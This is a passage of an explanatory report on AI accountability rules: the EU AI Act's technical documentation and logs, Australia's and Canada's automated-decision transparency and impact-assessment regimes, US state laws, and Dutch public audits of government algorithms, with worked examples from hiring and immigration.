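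artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the original starting date. The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment that postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, left the article's wording unchanged. How much use people can make of the right before those duties begin is uncertain.

### Australia's privacy policies

Australia has chosen a much lighter duty. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act will have to describe their automated decisions in their privacy policies. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy regulator, set out the conditions in its *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026). The duty applies when an organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one, and the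 program uses personal information about the individual. The decision must also be one that could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests.

The policy must then state the kinds of personal information used, the kinds of decisions the program makes alone, and the kinds it helps people to make. The scope is broad enough to include a spreadsheet formula that scores callers to a domestic violence hotline so that staff know whom to answer first, but not one that only works out a caller's age from a date of birth. The OAIC announced its guidance in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026). HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, which summarises that guidance, notes that a manager's final approval does not by itself exempt a system from the duty. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision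 making transparency under the Privacy Act*, the duty applies to decisions made after it begins, even if the organisation collected the data earlier.

The OAIC acknowledges that the duty gives individuals no right to contest a decision or request information about it, and that organisations need not notify the people concerned. It also exempts commercially confidential information. Western Australia requires more of the bodies it regulates. Since 1 July 2026, they have had to notify people of significant automated decisions, explain on request how they use the system, and allow requests for human intervention.

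Under the national rule, CK could have read that her phone company used an automated credit check based on details such as her age and address. She would not have learned her score or that the agency had two contradictory assessments of her. But she could have read about the check before she applied, without a complaint or a lawsuit, and so could any journalist or researcher who wanted to know which companies use such checks.

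That benefit depends on organisations publishing what they should. In October 2025 the OAIC looked at 23 government agencies that had legal authority to automate decisions and were already subject to a separate duty to publish operational information. Only 17% disclosed that they used automation in decision-making. Outside sources suggested that another 9% used it without saying so, and the regulator could not tell whether the remaining 74% did. Organisations that fail to meet the Privacy Act's transparency requirements do at least face penalties of up to $66,000, according to MinterEllison's *OAIC ramps up privacy enforcement*.

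## The EU AI Act's technical file for high-risk systems

Before a company puts a high-risk AI system on the market, it must write a technical file showing that the system meets the AI Act's requirements, and keep the file up to date. This is the Act's main documentation duty, and it serves public authorities, whereas the explanation rights in the GDPR and in Article 86 of the Act serve the person affected by a decision. High-risk systems include those used in areas listed in Annex III, such as credit, education, policing and recruitment, as well as AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices.

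Suppose a software company sells a neural network that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain uses it to hire staff. The company is the provider and the supermarket chain is the deployer. Annex III covers systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates, so the network needs a technical file.

### New dates, nearly the same duties

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start of most duties for high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, including the ranking network, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amendment. The preamble to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in the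 technical standards and national bodies that companies were supposed to rely on. Some papers from 2026, including Paul and Nandy's *Governance-as-Code* (2026), still give the original date.

The postponement covers only part of the Act. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that 2 August 2026 remains the general starting date, including for the articles on inspection. Authorities therefore already have the power to read technical files, although companies do not yet have to write them.

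A system already on the market when the duties for high-risk systems begin is subject to them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the company launches its network in November 2027 and never redesigns it, it may never have to prepare the file. The exemption is temporary for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

The amendment did not change Annex IV, which lists what the file must contain. The European Commission's *Article 11* shows one change to the article on technical documentation. Small and medium-sized enterprises could already supply the listed information in a simplified way, and companies that have just outgrown that category now can too. To do so, they must use a form that the Commission is to draw up. Many sellers of recruitment software are probably small enough to qualify, so the detail in their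 files will depend largely on what the form requires.

The Omnibus also shortened the public database entry for providers who conclude that their Annex III system is not high-risk. They must still document that conclusion, and according to the preamble on EUR-Lex, authorities should be able to request the documentation.

### What the company has to write down

The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists nine headings. Some are formalities, such as a copy of the provider's declaration that the system complies. The table shows what the company might enter under the headings that matter most to an applicant.

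| Part of the file | Possible entry for the ranking network |
|---|---|
| Purpose and version | Ranks applicants for shop and warehouse jobs; version 4.2, successor to 4.1 |
| Design choices | Predicts whether a recruiter would invite the applicant to an interview; ignores names and gender |
| Training data | 200,000 applications to 30 employers, with their origin, labelling and cleaning |
| Tests | Signed and dated reports on 10,000 applications that the network did not see in training |
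| Known limits | Less reliable for foreign qualifications and very short CVs; accuracy for each group |
| Human oversight | Recruiters can open any application and override the ranking |
| Changes | Retraining every three months by a fixed procedure |
| Monitoring after sale | A plan for collecting complaints and error rates from employers |

The entry on design choices may be the most revealing. Annex IV requires the provider to state what the system is designed to optimise for, which here is agreement with recruiters' past invitations. A reader can therefore tell, without inspecting the network's weights, that it learned to imitate those recruiters, including any prejudices they had.

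Filling in the file is harder if the company builds its product on somebody else's language model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, studied this case with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The system extracts facts from CVs and job descriptions, converts them into rows of numbers, scores how well they match and produces a shortlist for recruiters. The team turned Annex IV and the Act's technical requirements into questions for developers. Answering them can require information that only the language model's developer has, although the company selling the recruitment system is responsible for complying.

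The Omnibus may narrow this gap. Under the amended Article 25, a company that supplies an AI model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access the provider will get. Breaking the article's rules can now lead to a fine. But a small software company may still have little power to negotiate with a large model developer.

### Logs and how long they last

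The technical file describes the system in general, so an investigator who wants to know what happened to one applicant also needs logs. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and major changes, and monitor the system in use.

The article sets out minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. These systems must log the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The provider of a hiring tool has to work out which events are relevant. aai-institute's *Record keeping* recommends logging inputs, outputs, timestamps, expected outputs and any changes made by users. An investigator could reconstruct most of what happened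 from these records and the model's version number, but a log limited to crashes and software updates would be of almost no use to an applicant.

Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical file available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. If an applicant first suspects discrimination after a year, the provider may still have its test reports after every record of the applicant's score has been deleted.

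### The employer's assessment

Article 27 of the Act also requires some deployers to assess how a system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often, as well as which groups it may affect and what specific harm it may cause them. They must also describe who will oversee the system and what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. They then send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

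The supermarket doesn't have to do this assessment. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems that score credit or price life and health insurance. *Recital 96* of the Act justifies including some private companies because services such as healthcare, education and housing serve the public interest. A public hospital that used the same network to hire porters would have to do an assessment, although rejection would harm its applicants no more than the supermarket's. The supermarket may still need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. Deployers who must do both assessments can now reuse parts of the data protection assessment in the one the Act requires.

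Even the hospital would depend on the provider for much of what it wrote. It knows its own applicants and jobs, but its account of the network's errors would come mostly from the provider's instructions.

### Turning vague requirements into checks

The file must show compliance with requirements that are often vague. For example, the Act requires "appropriate" accuracy and robustness, and an examination of the data for "possible biases". Several research groups have tried to turn such wording into something an assessor can check.

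*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the duties into eleven groups. It matches each group with controls, which examine procedures and safeguards, and tests, which measure how a system behaves. Its checks on robustness include stress tests and simulated attacks, but all seven of its checks on human oversight and autonomy are controls. An assessor could therefore learn that the supermarket's recruiters can override the ranking, but not whether they ever do.

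*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) tries a more automated approach on a real CV-ranking tool whose code is public. The program, TERE4AI, searches a system's documentation for 44 facts that determine how the Act classifies it, then uses language models to write requirements for that system. It found only six of the 44 facts in the tool's documentation, partly because some of them concern practices that the Act bans and that a hiring tool has little reason to mention.

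The program generated 126 requirements for the tool. Five experts in AI ethics rated a sample of 37 requirements, 18 for this tool and 19 for a medical imaging system, and the majority found nearly all of them correct, complete, clear and specific. The program thus seems good at identifying what developers have to do. The ratings do not show whether developers have met the requirements, and the researchers do not claim that following them would amount to compliance.

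Paul and Nandy wrote 43 pass-or-fail checks, many of which run automatically when developers release software. Where the Act requires an "appropriate" level, the checks require the provider to declare a number and justify it, which gives an authority something specific to dispute. They tried the checks on two companies' systems, a high-risk advisory chatbot and a lower-risk content generator. The checks found everything that a manual expert audit had found, including three violations that could bring fines, and took about 75% less labour. However, two systems are a small sample, and the comparison cannot reveal problems that both methods missed.

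They also describe how a file can go out of date without anyone breaking a rule. In their example, a team rebuilds the collection of documents that a chatbot consults, and its rate of made-up answers rises from 4% to 9%. The model's weights have not changed, so nobody orders a new assessment. The Act requires one only after a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition, which covers changes that the original assessment did not foresee and that affect compliance, as well as changes to the system's purpose. If the company with the ranking network describes its quarterly retraining in the file in advance, it can probably continue without a new assessment, even though each version will rank some applicants differently.

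### Who examines the file

For every area in Annex III except biometrics, the provider that wrote the file is also the first to assess it. Article 43 prescribes the procedure in Annex VI, known as internal control. Without outside involvement, the provider checks its own quality management, compares its file with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plans match the file. Biometric systems need an independent certifier, called a notified body, unless the provider has fully applied official standards. According to the Act's preamble, lawmakers limited certifiers' role, at least at first, because certifiers have little experience with risks of this kind.

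Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, use a mathematical model to show why good paperwork and continuing harm can go together. A vendor chooses how easy its system is to audit and how much effort to put into preventing harm. The customer then decides how closely to monitor the system. In their worked example, the probability of harm is 0.6 minus the vendor's effort. The vendor makes its system just auditable enough to satisfy buyers, and its most profitable level of effort, up to a maximum of 0.6, is

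effort = 1 − exp(−0.2 − m) / (1 + m) + D

Here m is the customer's monitoring, D is the strength of independent audits, and 0.2 is the level of auditability that buyers insist on.

If changing vendors is very costly, monitoring helps the customer little, because it cannot credibly threaten to leave. Monitoring falls to 0.03, effort is 0.23 and the probability of harm is 0.37. Easier switching raises monitoring to 0.10 and cuts the probability of harm to 0.27. With D at 1, effort reaches its maximum and harm falls to zero. The audits alone would then be enough, because the formula gives more than 0.6 even without monitoring. Burnat and Davidson chose these values for illustration, so the example does not show how large the effect is in practice. But the incentive is plausible for the ranking network, since a supermarket that has built its hiring around one product will be reluctant to replace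 it.

Article 21 requires the provider to give public authorities the documentation, and any logs it controls, when they make a reasoned request. Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as their work requires it. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and if testing and checks based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient. They must keep what they obtain confidential. If a developer of general-purpose models had built the ranking system on its own model, the Commission's AI Office would supervise the system instead of a national authority.

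The order of steps in Article 74 protects trade secrets, but the article does not mention a neural network's weights, and the source code is of limited use without them. Annex VII, the procedure for outside certification, gives certifiers access to a trained model and its parameters as a last resort, but hiring tools do not go through that procedure. Authorities may be able to obtain the weights under their general powers over products, though the AI Act would be clearer if it stated this.

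Article 77 also gives equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights access to the documentation. Since the Omnibus, they request it from the market surveillance authority, which must get it from the provider or deployer if necessary. If the documents don't settle whether somebody has broken the law, these bodies may ask the authority to organise tests of the system (ai-act-law.eu).

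The supermarket receives instructions for use, not the whole file. Applicants have no right to read the file at all.

### One rejected applicant

Suppose the network scores a woman 61 and ranks her 48th for a warehouse job, and recruiters read only the top 20 applications. She complains, and an investigator at the authority obtains a complete file and good logs.

The investigator can probably establish which version ranked her, because the file lists the versions and the changes between them. Even if the log entry gives only a time, that should be enough to identify the version. But the investigator may not be able to repeat the calculation. Neither Annex IV nor Article 12 expressly requires the company to keep the weights of old versions, so the network described in a complete file may no longer exist.

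The investigator can also see what data the score was based on. The file describes the 200,000 past applications, and Article 74 lets the authority inspect them. The log should show what the system extracted from the woman's CV. If the system misread a forklift licence or missed her last job, the investigator can find the mistake, provided she complained before the log expired.

The file also includes error rates for each group, but the provider has some choice over how to present them. Suppose the test of 10,000 applications produced these results.

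| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Recruiters invited the applicant | 1,200 | 800 |
| Invited, but the network ranked them too low | 180 (15%) | 176 (22%) |
| Not invited, but the network ranked them high | 420 | 224 |
| All errors | 600 (10%) | 400 (10%) |

The company could truthfully report 90% accuracy for both sexes even though the network misses 22% of the women whom recruiters wanted to see and 15% of the men. Annex IV requires accuracy figures for particular groups, measures of potentially discriminatory effects and a justification of the chosen measures, so a careful investigator would ask for the full table. Even that table treats the recruiters' decisions as correct, so if they had unfairly turned women away, it would count the network as accurate for doing the same.

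Rechecking the figures may be harder for ethnicity than for sex. The Omnibus lets providers use specially protected data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias when other data is not enough. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. An investigator may therefore find an error rate for an ethnic group but not the data needed to check it.

The file is much less useful for finding out why the network scored this woman at 61. Annex IV requires an account of the system's general logic and "the relevance of the different parameters". For a points formula, that could come close to a full explanation. For a network with millions of weights, the company can truthfully say little more than that the score predicts recruiters' invitations from the text of a CV and a job description. If the old weights still exist, the investigator can rerun the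 network and reproduce the score, as with the lender's network, but this won't explain it. The file must also describe any tools that help recruiters interpret the scores, but these usually offer only post-hoc explanations. The supermarket has nothing better on which to base the explanation it owes the woman under Article 86.

The investigator also cannot tell from the file whether the network uses a proxy for sex. The company removed names and gender from the CVs, but a network can still respond to things that are more common among women, as Amazon's recruitment tool did. Suppose it subtracts 10 points for a career break, which 40% of women and 5% of men have had, and adds 10 for voluntary work, which 50% of women and 15% of men list. Women lose an average of 4 points and gain 5, while men lose 0.5 and gain 1.5. Both sexes gain 1 point overall, so comparing average scores would show no difference.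 But a woman with a career break and no voluntary work still loses 10 points for something eight times as common among women as among men.

A gap between the groups would not prove that the network uses a proxy either. The 22% in the table could arise because the training data contained few women who had applied for warehouse jobs, which would make the network less accurate on their CVs.

To investigate further, the authority needs the working network. It could insert a two-year break into thousands of CVs and see how far the scores fall. Paul and Nandy check for bias in a similar way, by changing a stated characteristic such as gender, keeping the rest of a request the same and comparing the results. Changing only the gender would reveal nothing here, because the network never receives it. The investigator has to guess which other details might stand in for gender and test each one. A network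 that reads free text may respond to combinations of words that nobody would think to test, and the company cannot list combinations in its file that it has not found.

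## Canada's scored impact assessment for government decisions

Canada's federal government requires its departments to assess an automated decision system before they use it, and to publish the results. Officials answer a questionnaire in which most answers carry points, and the total determines what safeguards the system needs. The completed questionnaire is public, unlike the EU's technical file.

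The rules are in a directive from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal spending and administration. The directive took effect in April 2019, and departments had to comply by April 2020. It is an internal policy, not an act of Parliament, so a department that ignores it answers mainly to the Treasury Board.

### Who completes it and when

The duty falls on the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program, or on another official named by the department head. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system that makes an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client, whether the system follows simple rules or uses a neural network. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes partly automated decisions and gives permits, benefits and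 the launch of an investigation as examples. Systems still in testing are exempt.

Officials fill in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that their answers match the system they built. They publish the second version on the government's open data portal. After that, they must review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

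The directive also gives the government an audit right. A department that licenses proprietary software must make sure that the government can access and test it for an audit, investigation or court case, and can authorise outsiders to do the same. A person whom the system turns down cannot use this right. Houston's school district had no such right for its teacher scores.

### From answers to a level

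The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current questionnaire, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk points add up to the raw impact score, which can reach 169. The mitigation score can reach 77.

The last column shows how a department's answers might score if it wanted to use a neural network to decide disability benefit claims.

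| Risk area | What the questions cover | Maximum | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, clients' circumstances, legal authority | 22 | 12 |
| System | Capabilities, who built it, who is accountable | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs, learns in use, or uses protected characteristics | 15 | 13 |
| Decision | The type of decision | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health and income, and whether they are reversible | 52 | 26 |
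| Data | Personal information, security, sources | 55 | 30 |
| Raw impact score | | 169 | 95 |

The mitigation questions ask about consultation, data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, which includes audit trails and appeals. They affect the result only through a single threshold:

- If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the current score equals the raw score.
- If it is 80% or more, the current score is the raw score minus 15%.

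The current score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level. Level I runs up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, and Level III from 51% to 75%. Level IV starts at 76%.

The department needs 62 mitigation points, since 80% of 77 is 61.6. With 61, its current score stays at 95, or 56%, and the system is at Level III. With 62, the score falls to 95 × 0.85 = 80.75, or 48%, and the system is at Level II. Any system with a raw score from 87 to 99 can drop from Level III to Level II in the same way.

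A department can easily earn one point. A form from 2023, for example, gave a point for having a way to collect feedback from the system's users. The deduction here removes 14.25 points, more than the 13 that the department received for using an algorithm that is hard to explain. Good record-keeping and consultation can therefore cancel out the entire penalty for opacity, although neither makes the network's decisions easier to explain.

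Another instruction lowers scores by requiring officials who don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the fewest points. This is prudent for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But it can understate risk, since a department that has never looked into a danger scores the same as one that has ruled it out.

### What each level requires

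These are the main duties in the 2023 text of the directive.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | As Level III |
| Explanation | General, published | Individual, with any refusal | As Level II | As Level II |
| Human involvement | None required | None required | A human makes the final decision | As Level III |
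| Approval | None | None | Head of department | Treasury Board |

A department may publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting an expert. At Level II and above, it must also analyse how the project affects people of different genders and other groups.

For the disability benefit, the 62nd mitigation point would remove the two most demanding requirements in the table, which are that a human make the final decision and that the head of the department approve the system. Losing the human decision would probably matter more to a claimant.

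The Treasury Board amended the directive in June 2025. An earlier draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the overall structure but proposed more duties for the lower impact levels. Level I systems would need a notice, and an assistant deputy minister would have to approve systems at Levels I and II. Departments would give refused clients the principal factors behind the output, "such as a description of the decision tree, scoring or weights". A department could do this for a points formula, but for a neural network it would face the same difficulty as a company under the GDPR.

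### A work permit tool that scored 52

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses two similar tools to sort work permit applications from people already in Canada. The tools identify routine applications and automatically confirm that these applicants are eligible. They send the rest to officers. Officers also check every applicant for grounds of exclusion, such as security concerns, and make all final decisions. The tools cannot refuse anyone. IRCC staff wrote the tools' rules by hand, without machine learning.

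IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) covers both tools and shows the points for each answer. The maximum raw score at the time was 126, according to an earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

| Risk area | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 9 | 27 |
| Algorithm | 0 | 6 |
| Decision | 1 | 7 |
| Impact | 20 | 42 |
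| Data | 22 | 44 |
| Raw impact score | 52 | 126 |

The department gave itself 4 points because the stakes of the decisions were very high, 4 for connecting the tools to other IT systems, and 4 because one part of the organisation had built them for another to use. It chose "little to no impact", worth 1 point each, for rights, dignity, health, income and the environment, reasoning that the tools could only approve.

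Its mitigation score was 35 out of 46, two points short of the threshold for a deduction, so the current score stayed at 52. That is 41% of the maximum, or Level II. The department had to publish an expert review, analyse the effects on different groups, post a notice, document the tools for staff and explain refusals. It also chose to leave final decisions to officers, although this was not required.

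The algorithm area scored zero because IRCC answered no to both of its questions, which were whether the algorithm was a trade secret and whether it would be hard to interpret or explain. Both answers seem accurate. Yet IRCC also wrote on the form that the rules "may not be disclosed to the public", to protect the integrity of the immigration system. The tools are therefore opaque to applicants, but the secrecy added no points because the secret belongs to a government, not a company.

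If IRCC had answered yes to both questions, the score would have risen by at most 6 points, to 58 points (46%), and the tools would have stayed at Level II. Its answers to these questions would therefore not have triggered any extra duties, even if it had replaced its readable rules with a secret neural network that nobody could explain.

Some written answers give little detail. In response to a question about the criteria that the tools apply to clients' data, IRCC wrote that it checked the data for gaps and errors and vetted its rules for relevance and bias, but it named no criteria. It earned 2 points for having a documented process to test data for bias, regardless of the test results. It had not published that process, so it earned no points for publication.

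The reasoning about impact also leaves out applicants the tools do not approve. Officers receive a spreadsheet showing how the tools sorted each application. IRCC trains them to ignore the sorting, and according to its manual, the categories do not indicate risk. IRCC also monitors whether officers agree with the tools' approvals. That check could catch an approval given too easily, but it would miss an officer who reads "complex" as a warning and refuses more often. IRCC could test for this effect by giving officers the same applications with and without the label and comparing their decisions, but the questionnaire does not call for such a test.

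### Systems with no assessment, or a late one

In November 2025 the government published its first register of the AI systems it uses. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) presents the register as a way for Canadians to see where and how departments use AI. The register lists 409 systems, while the open data portal holds only a few dozen impact assessments. The directive covers only systems that help make decisions about clients, which excludes a translation tool or a program for sorting scientific images, so the gap does not mean that hundreds of systems break the rules. The register also does not show how many assessments are missing.

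According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, officials compiled the register from existing documents, including impact assessments, answers to Parliament and freedom of information requests. A system that none of these documents mentioned could easily be missing. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das and Ahmed (2026) analysed all 409 entries and argue that the design of such a register helps determine what officials can be held accountable for, so it does not neutrally reflect what government does. In its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, the Government of Canada promises a second version by the end of 2026, with information on how each model was trained and how departments look for bias.

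The immigration department (IRCC) shows more clearly which tools lack an assessment, because it lists its tools with the status of each assessment. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), an answer to a question in Parliament, counted seven published assessments. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* now lists nine tools that automate all or part of a decision, and eight have a completed assessment. The exception is the tool for the electronic travel authorization, which many visitors need before they fly to Canada. It is among the most automated on the list, because it can approve an application from start to finish without an officer. IRCC considers an assessment unnecessary because the tool is older than the requirement.

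IRCC also exempts four tools that assign applications to officers, including one for study permits, because they neither make nor recommend a decision. It has assessed other sorting tools only when they are part of a system that also approves applications. This reading of the directive is defensible, but the directive also covers "a related assessment about a client", and a sorting tool could influence officers just as much whether or not it approves anyone.

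In 2018, IRCC began using machine-learned rules to sort some visa applications from abroad, but it did not publish an impact assessment of the system until 2022. Three days later, IRCC (2022) announced that it would extend the system, which had already processed more than a million applications, to all visa applications from abroad. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) came with an expert review that the National Research Council had written in 2018, before the directive existed, and acknowledges that the review does not cover everything the directive requires. IRCC may have broken no rule, since the directive originally applied only to systems developed or bought after April 2020. Still, an assessment written after four years of use can do little to influence the system's design.

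### When departments score themselves

The officials who complete the questionnaire usually want the system to go ahead, and a lower score means less work and fewer approvals. They can get a lower score without lying, because some answers are matters of judgement, such as whether an effect is "little to no" or "moderate" and whether a group of clients is vulnerable. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), for example, decided that people seeking work permits were not vulnerable.

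Peer review is the main outside check, but it begins only at Level II. If a department wrongly places its system at Level I, it therefore avoids the review that might have caught the mistake. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes a Level I assessment of a machine-learning tool that helps staff prioritise employment insurance files. The tool scored 30, so neither peer review nor notice to claimants was required. That may well be the right level for a tool that organises a queue, but the rules did not require anyone outside the department to confirm it. When there is a review, the department chooses the reviewer and may publish only a summary, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

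The scores also depend far more on the setting than on how the model behaves. The work permit tools, with their handwritten rules, scored 22 points more than the machine-learning tool for employment insurance. A good argument for this is that a crude formula that decides who may stay in the country can do more damage than a sophisticated network that sorts mail, and that officials can describe the setting before anyone has built a model to test. But two systems in the same setting can have very different error rates, and the raw score on the 2023 form did not depend on how often the tools were wrong. Dutch public auditors have instead examined government models directly.

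Staff at the Treasury Board Secretariat, which maintains the questionnaire, described it to the World Privacy Forum (2024) as a work in progress. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd Review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2022) reports that consultation participants called for a public register, stronger oversight and better assessments. The Secretariat also proposed that year to require departments to publish their assessments before launch (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2022), and the 2023 text of the directive includes this requirement.

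The 2025 revision gave more weight to questions about the algorithm, which now account for 15 of 169 points (9%), up from 6 of 126 (5%). New questions cover how well the system performs for different groups of clients, which at least requires a department that has run no such tests to say so publicly. The draft revision also asked peer reviewers to examine the completed questionnaire along with the system, and told departments to record complaints and cases where staff overrule the software. Before launch, a senior official would send the Secretariat a summary of how the system was fair and effective.

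These changes give outsiders more to dispute, but the department still supplies the answers. The same draft dropped the section on penalties and the duty to release government-owned source code. The Secretariat can request evidence for any answer. Requesting it routinely, at least for systems just below a threshold, would probably improve the scores more than adding another set of questions.

### Private companies in California and Colorado

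California's privacy regulations, which took effect on 1 January 2026, apply a similar idea to private companies. A company must complete a risk assessment before it uses software to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in decisions about loans, housing, education, jobs or healthcare. It must also complete one before selling personal information or using data in certain other ways. Companies that were already doing any of these things have until the end of 2027 to complete their assessments.

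In the assessment, the company describes its purpose, the data, and the system's logic and limitations, then weighs the benefits against the possible harm and records whether it will go ahead. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing whose risks to privacy outweigh its benefits, but the company makes that judgment itself. The assessment has no points or levels, so a lender with a neural network could not use good paperwork to lower a score, though it could simply conclude that the benefits were greater.

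The public will not see the assessments that companies complete under California's rules. Companies send the state's privacy agency summary information and an executive's signed statement, first due in April 2028, and must hand over the full report within 30 days if the agency or the attorney general asks. A journalist can find the zero that IRCC gave its secret rules in Canada, but only an official who requested the full report could find a similar answer in California. California's rules are law, however, and companies that break them face fines. Their scope is narrower than that of Canada's directive, which covers software that only assists with decisions, because a company whose staff genuinely review each decision can fall outside California's rules on automated decisions.

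Colorado tried to go further with its AI Act of 2024, which would have required companies that use high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and to complete an impact assessment every year and after any substantial change. Businesses objected to the cost, and the legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026. In May 2026, before the Act took effect, lawmakers replaced it with a narrower law that begins in January 2027. The new law drops the compulsory impact assessments, but companies will still have to tell people when they use such systems, explain unfavourable decisions, and offer a way to correct data and ask for human review.

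## Dutch public auditors and the welfare fraud models

Canadian departments score their own systems, whereas in the Netherlands public auditors have examined government algorithms. Two Dutch cities that built models to look for welfare fraud have also given journalists access to them.

### Nine algorithms, one set of requirements

The Dutch constitution charges the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) with examining the state's income and spending, and the Government Accounts Act entitles it to inspect ministries' records. It can therefore audit an algorithm without a contract or a lawsuit. Its vice-president, Ewout Irrgang (2021), told a conference that it audits the ministries' annual reports every year to assess how ministers account for spending, management and results. The court can publish its findings and make recommendations, but it cannot order a minister to switch off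 a system.

The Netherlands Court of Audit wrote a framework for auditing algorithms because the government had no common list of basic requirements for them. *Understanding algorithms* (2021) introduced the framework, which covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT management and ethics. Its questions range from whether the data represent the people the model will assess to routine matters such as whether employees who leave lose their access.

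For *Algoritmes getoetst* ("Algorithms tested", 2022), the Algemene Rekenkamer applied the framework to nine algorithms. It chose them because they affected many people or seemed likely to cause trouble, so the results are weak evidence about government algorithms in general. Each agency had to explain, with documents, how it limited the risks on the list. At least two auditors rated each safeguard, asked the agency to comment, and then rated the safeguard again. An ineffective safeguard counted as a high risk unless something else made up for it, and one high risk on an important point was enough to fail an algorithm.

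| What the algorithm does | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assesses medical fitness to drive | Decision tree | Passed |
| Matches traffic fines to vehicle owners | Data exchange | Passed |
| Alerts municipalities to possible errors in welfare payments | Data exchange | Passed |
| Assesses claims for housing benefit | Decision tree | Failed, mainly on IT management |
| Assesses claims for the state pension | Decision tree | Failed, mainly on IT management |
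| Assesses claims for Covid support for businesses | Risk model | Failed, mainly on IT management |
| Checks whether a foreign national is already registered | Search function | Failed on several points |
| Checks the quality of passport photos | Image recognition | Failed on several points |
| Forecasts where and when crime is likely | Learning algorithm | Failed on several points |

The most common failure was in access control, which has little to do with machine learning. Six of the nine agencies could not tell whether only authorized employees could access or change the algorithm and its data.

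The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced the passport photo software under a contract with no clear terms about the algorithm, so the office did not know which variables it used. It could not check whether the software still worked, or whether it rejected photos of people of some nationalities more often. Image recognition software often relies on neural networks, which are hard to interpret even with access, but the office had not secured the right to inspect the software at all. Canada's directive requires departments to secure such access when they license software.

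The police forecasts were based on past crime data, which may overstate crime in neighbourhoods that officers had watched more closely. The police had not checked for this. They had also collected data on nationality that the forecasts did not use.

The Court saw most of the models and could explain in outline how they worked. It used documents and interviews to assess the agencies' safeguards, and did not run test cases. Most agencies did not check for bias, so the Court could not rule it out. A pass meant that the agency knew the risks of its algorithm and had them under control, but it did not show whether the decision tree had assessed a particular driver's medical condition correctly.

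The Court also examined only algorithms in current use, which excluded the most notorious one, a risk model that the tax authority's benefits office used from 2013 to 2020 to select applications for manual checks. The data protection authority found the model's use of nationality discriminatory. A scandal over nearly 35,000 parents wrongly accused of childcare benefit fraud brought down the government in 2021, although it remains unclear how much the model contributed. The Court added that when such models are switched off, the office needs more staff to check applications.

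The state secretary for digitisation promised to deal with the shortcomings, but she let agencies keep using the six algorithms that failed the audit in the meantime. She relied on the departments' own information and privacy officers, who considered the risks sufficiently controlled for the time being. Several agencies disputed the Court's conclusions. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) calls the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying.

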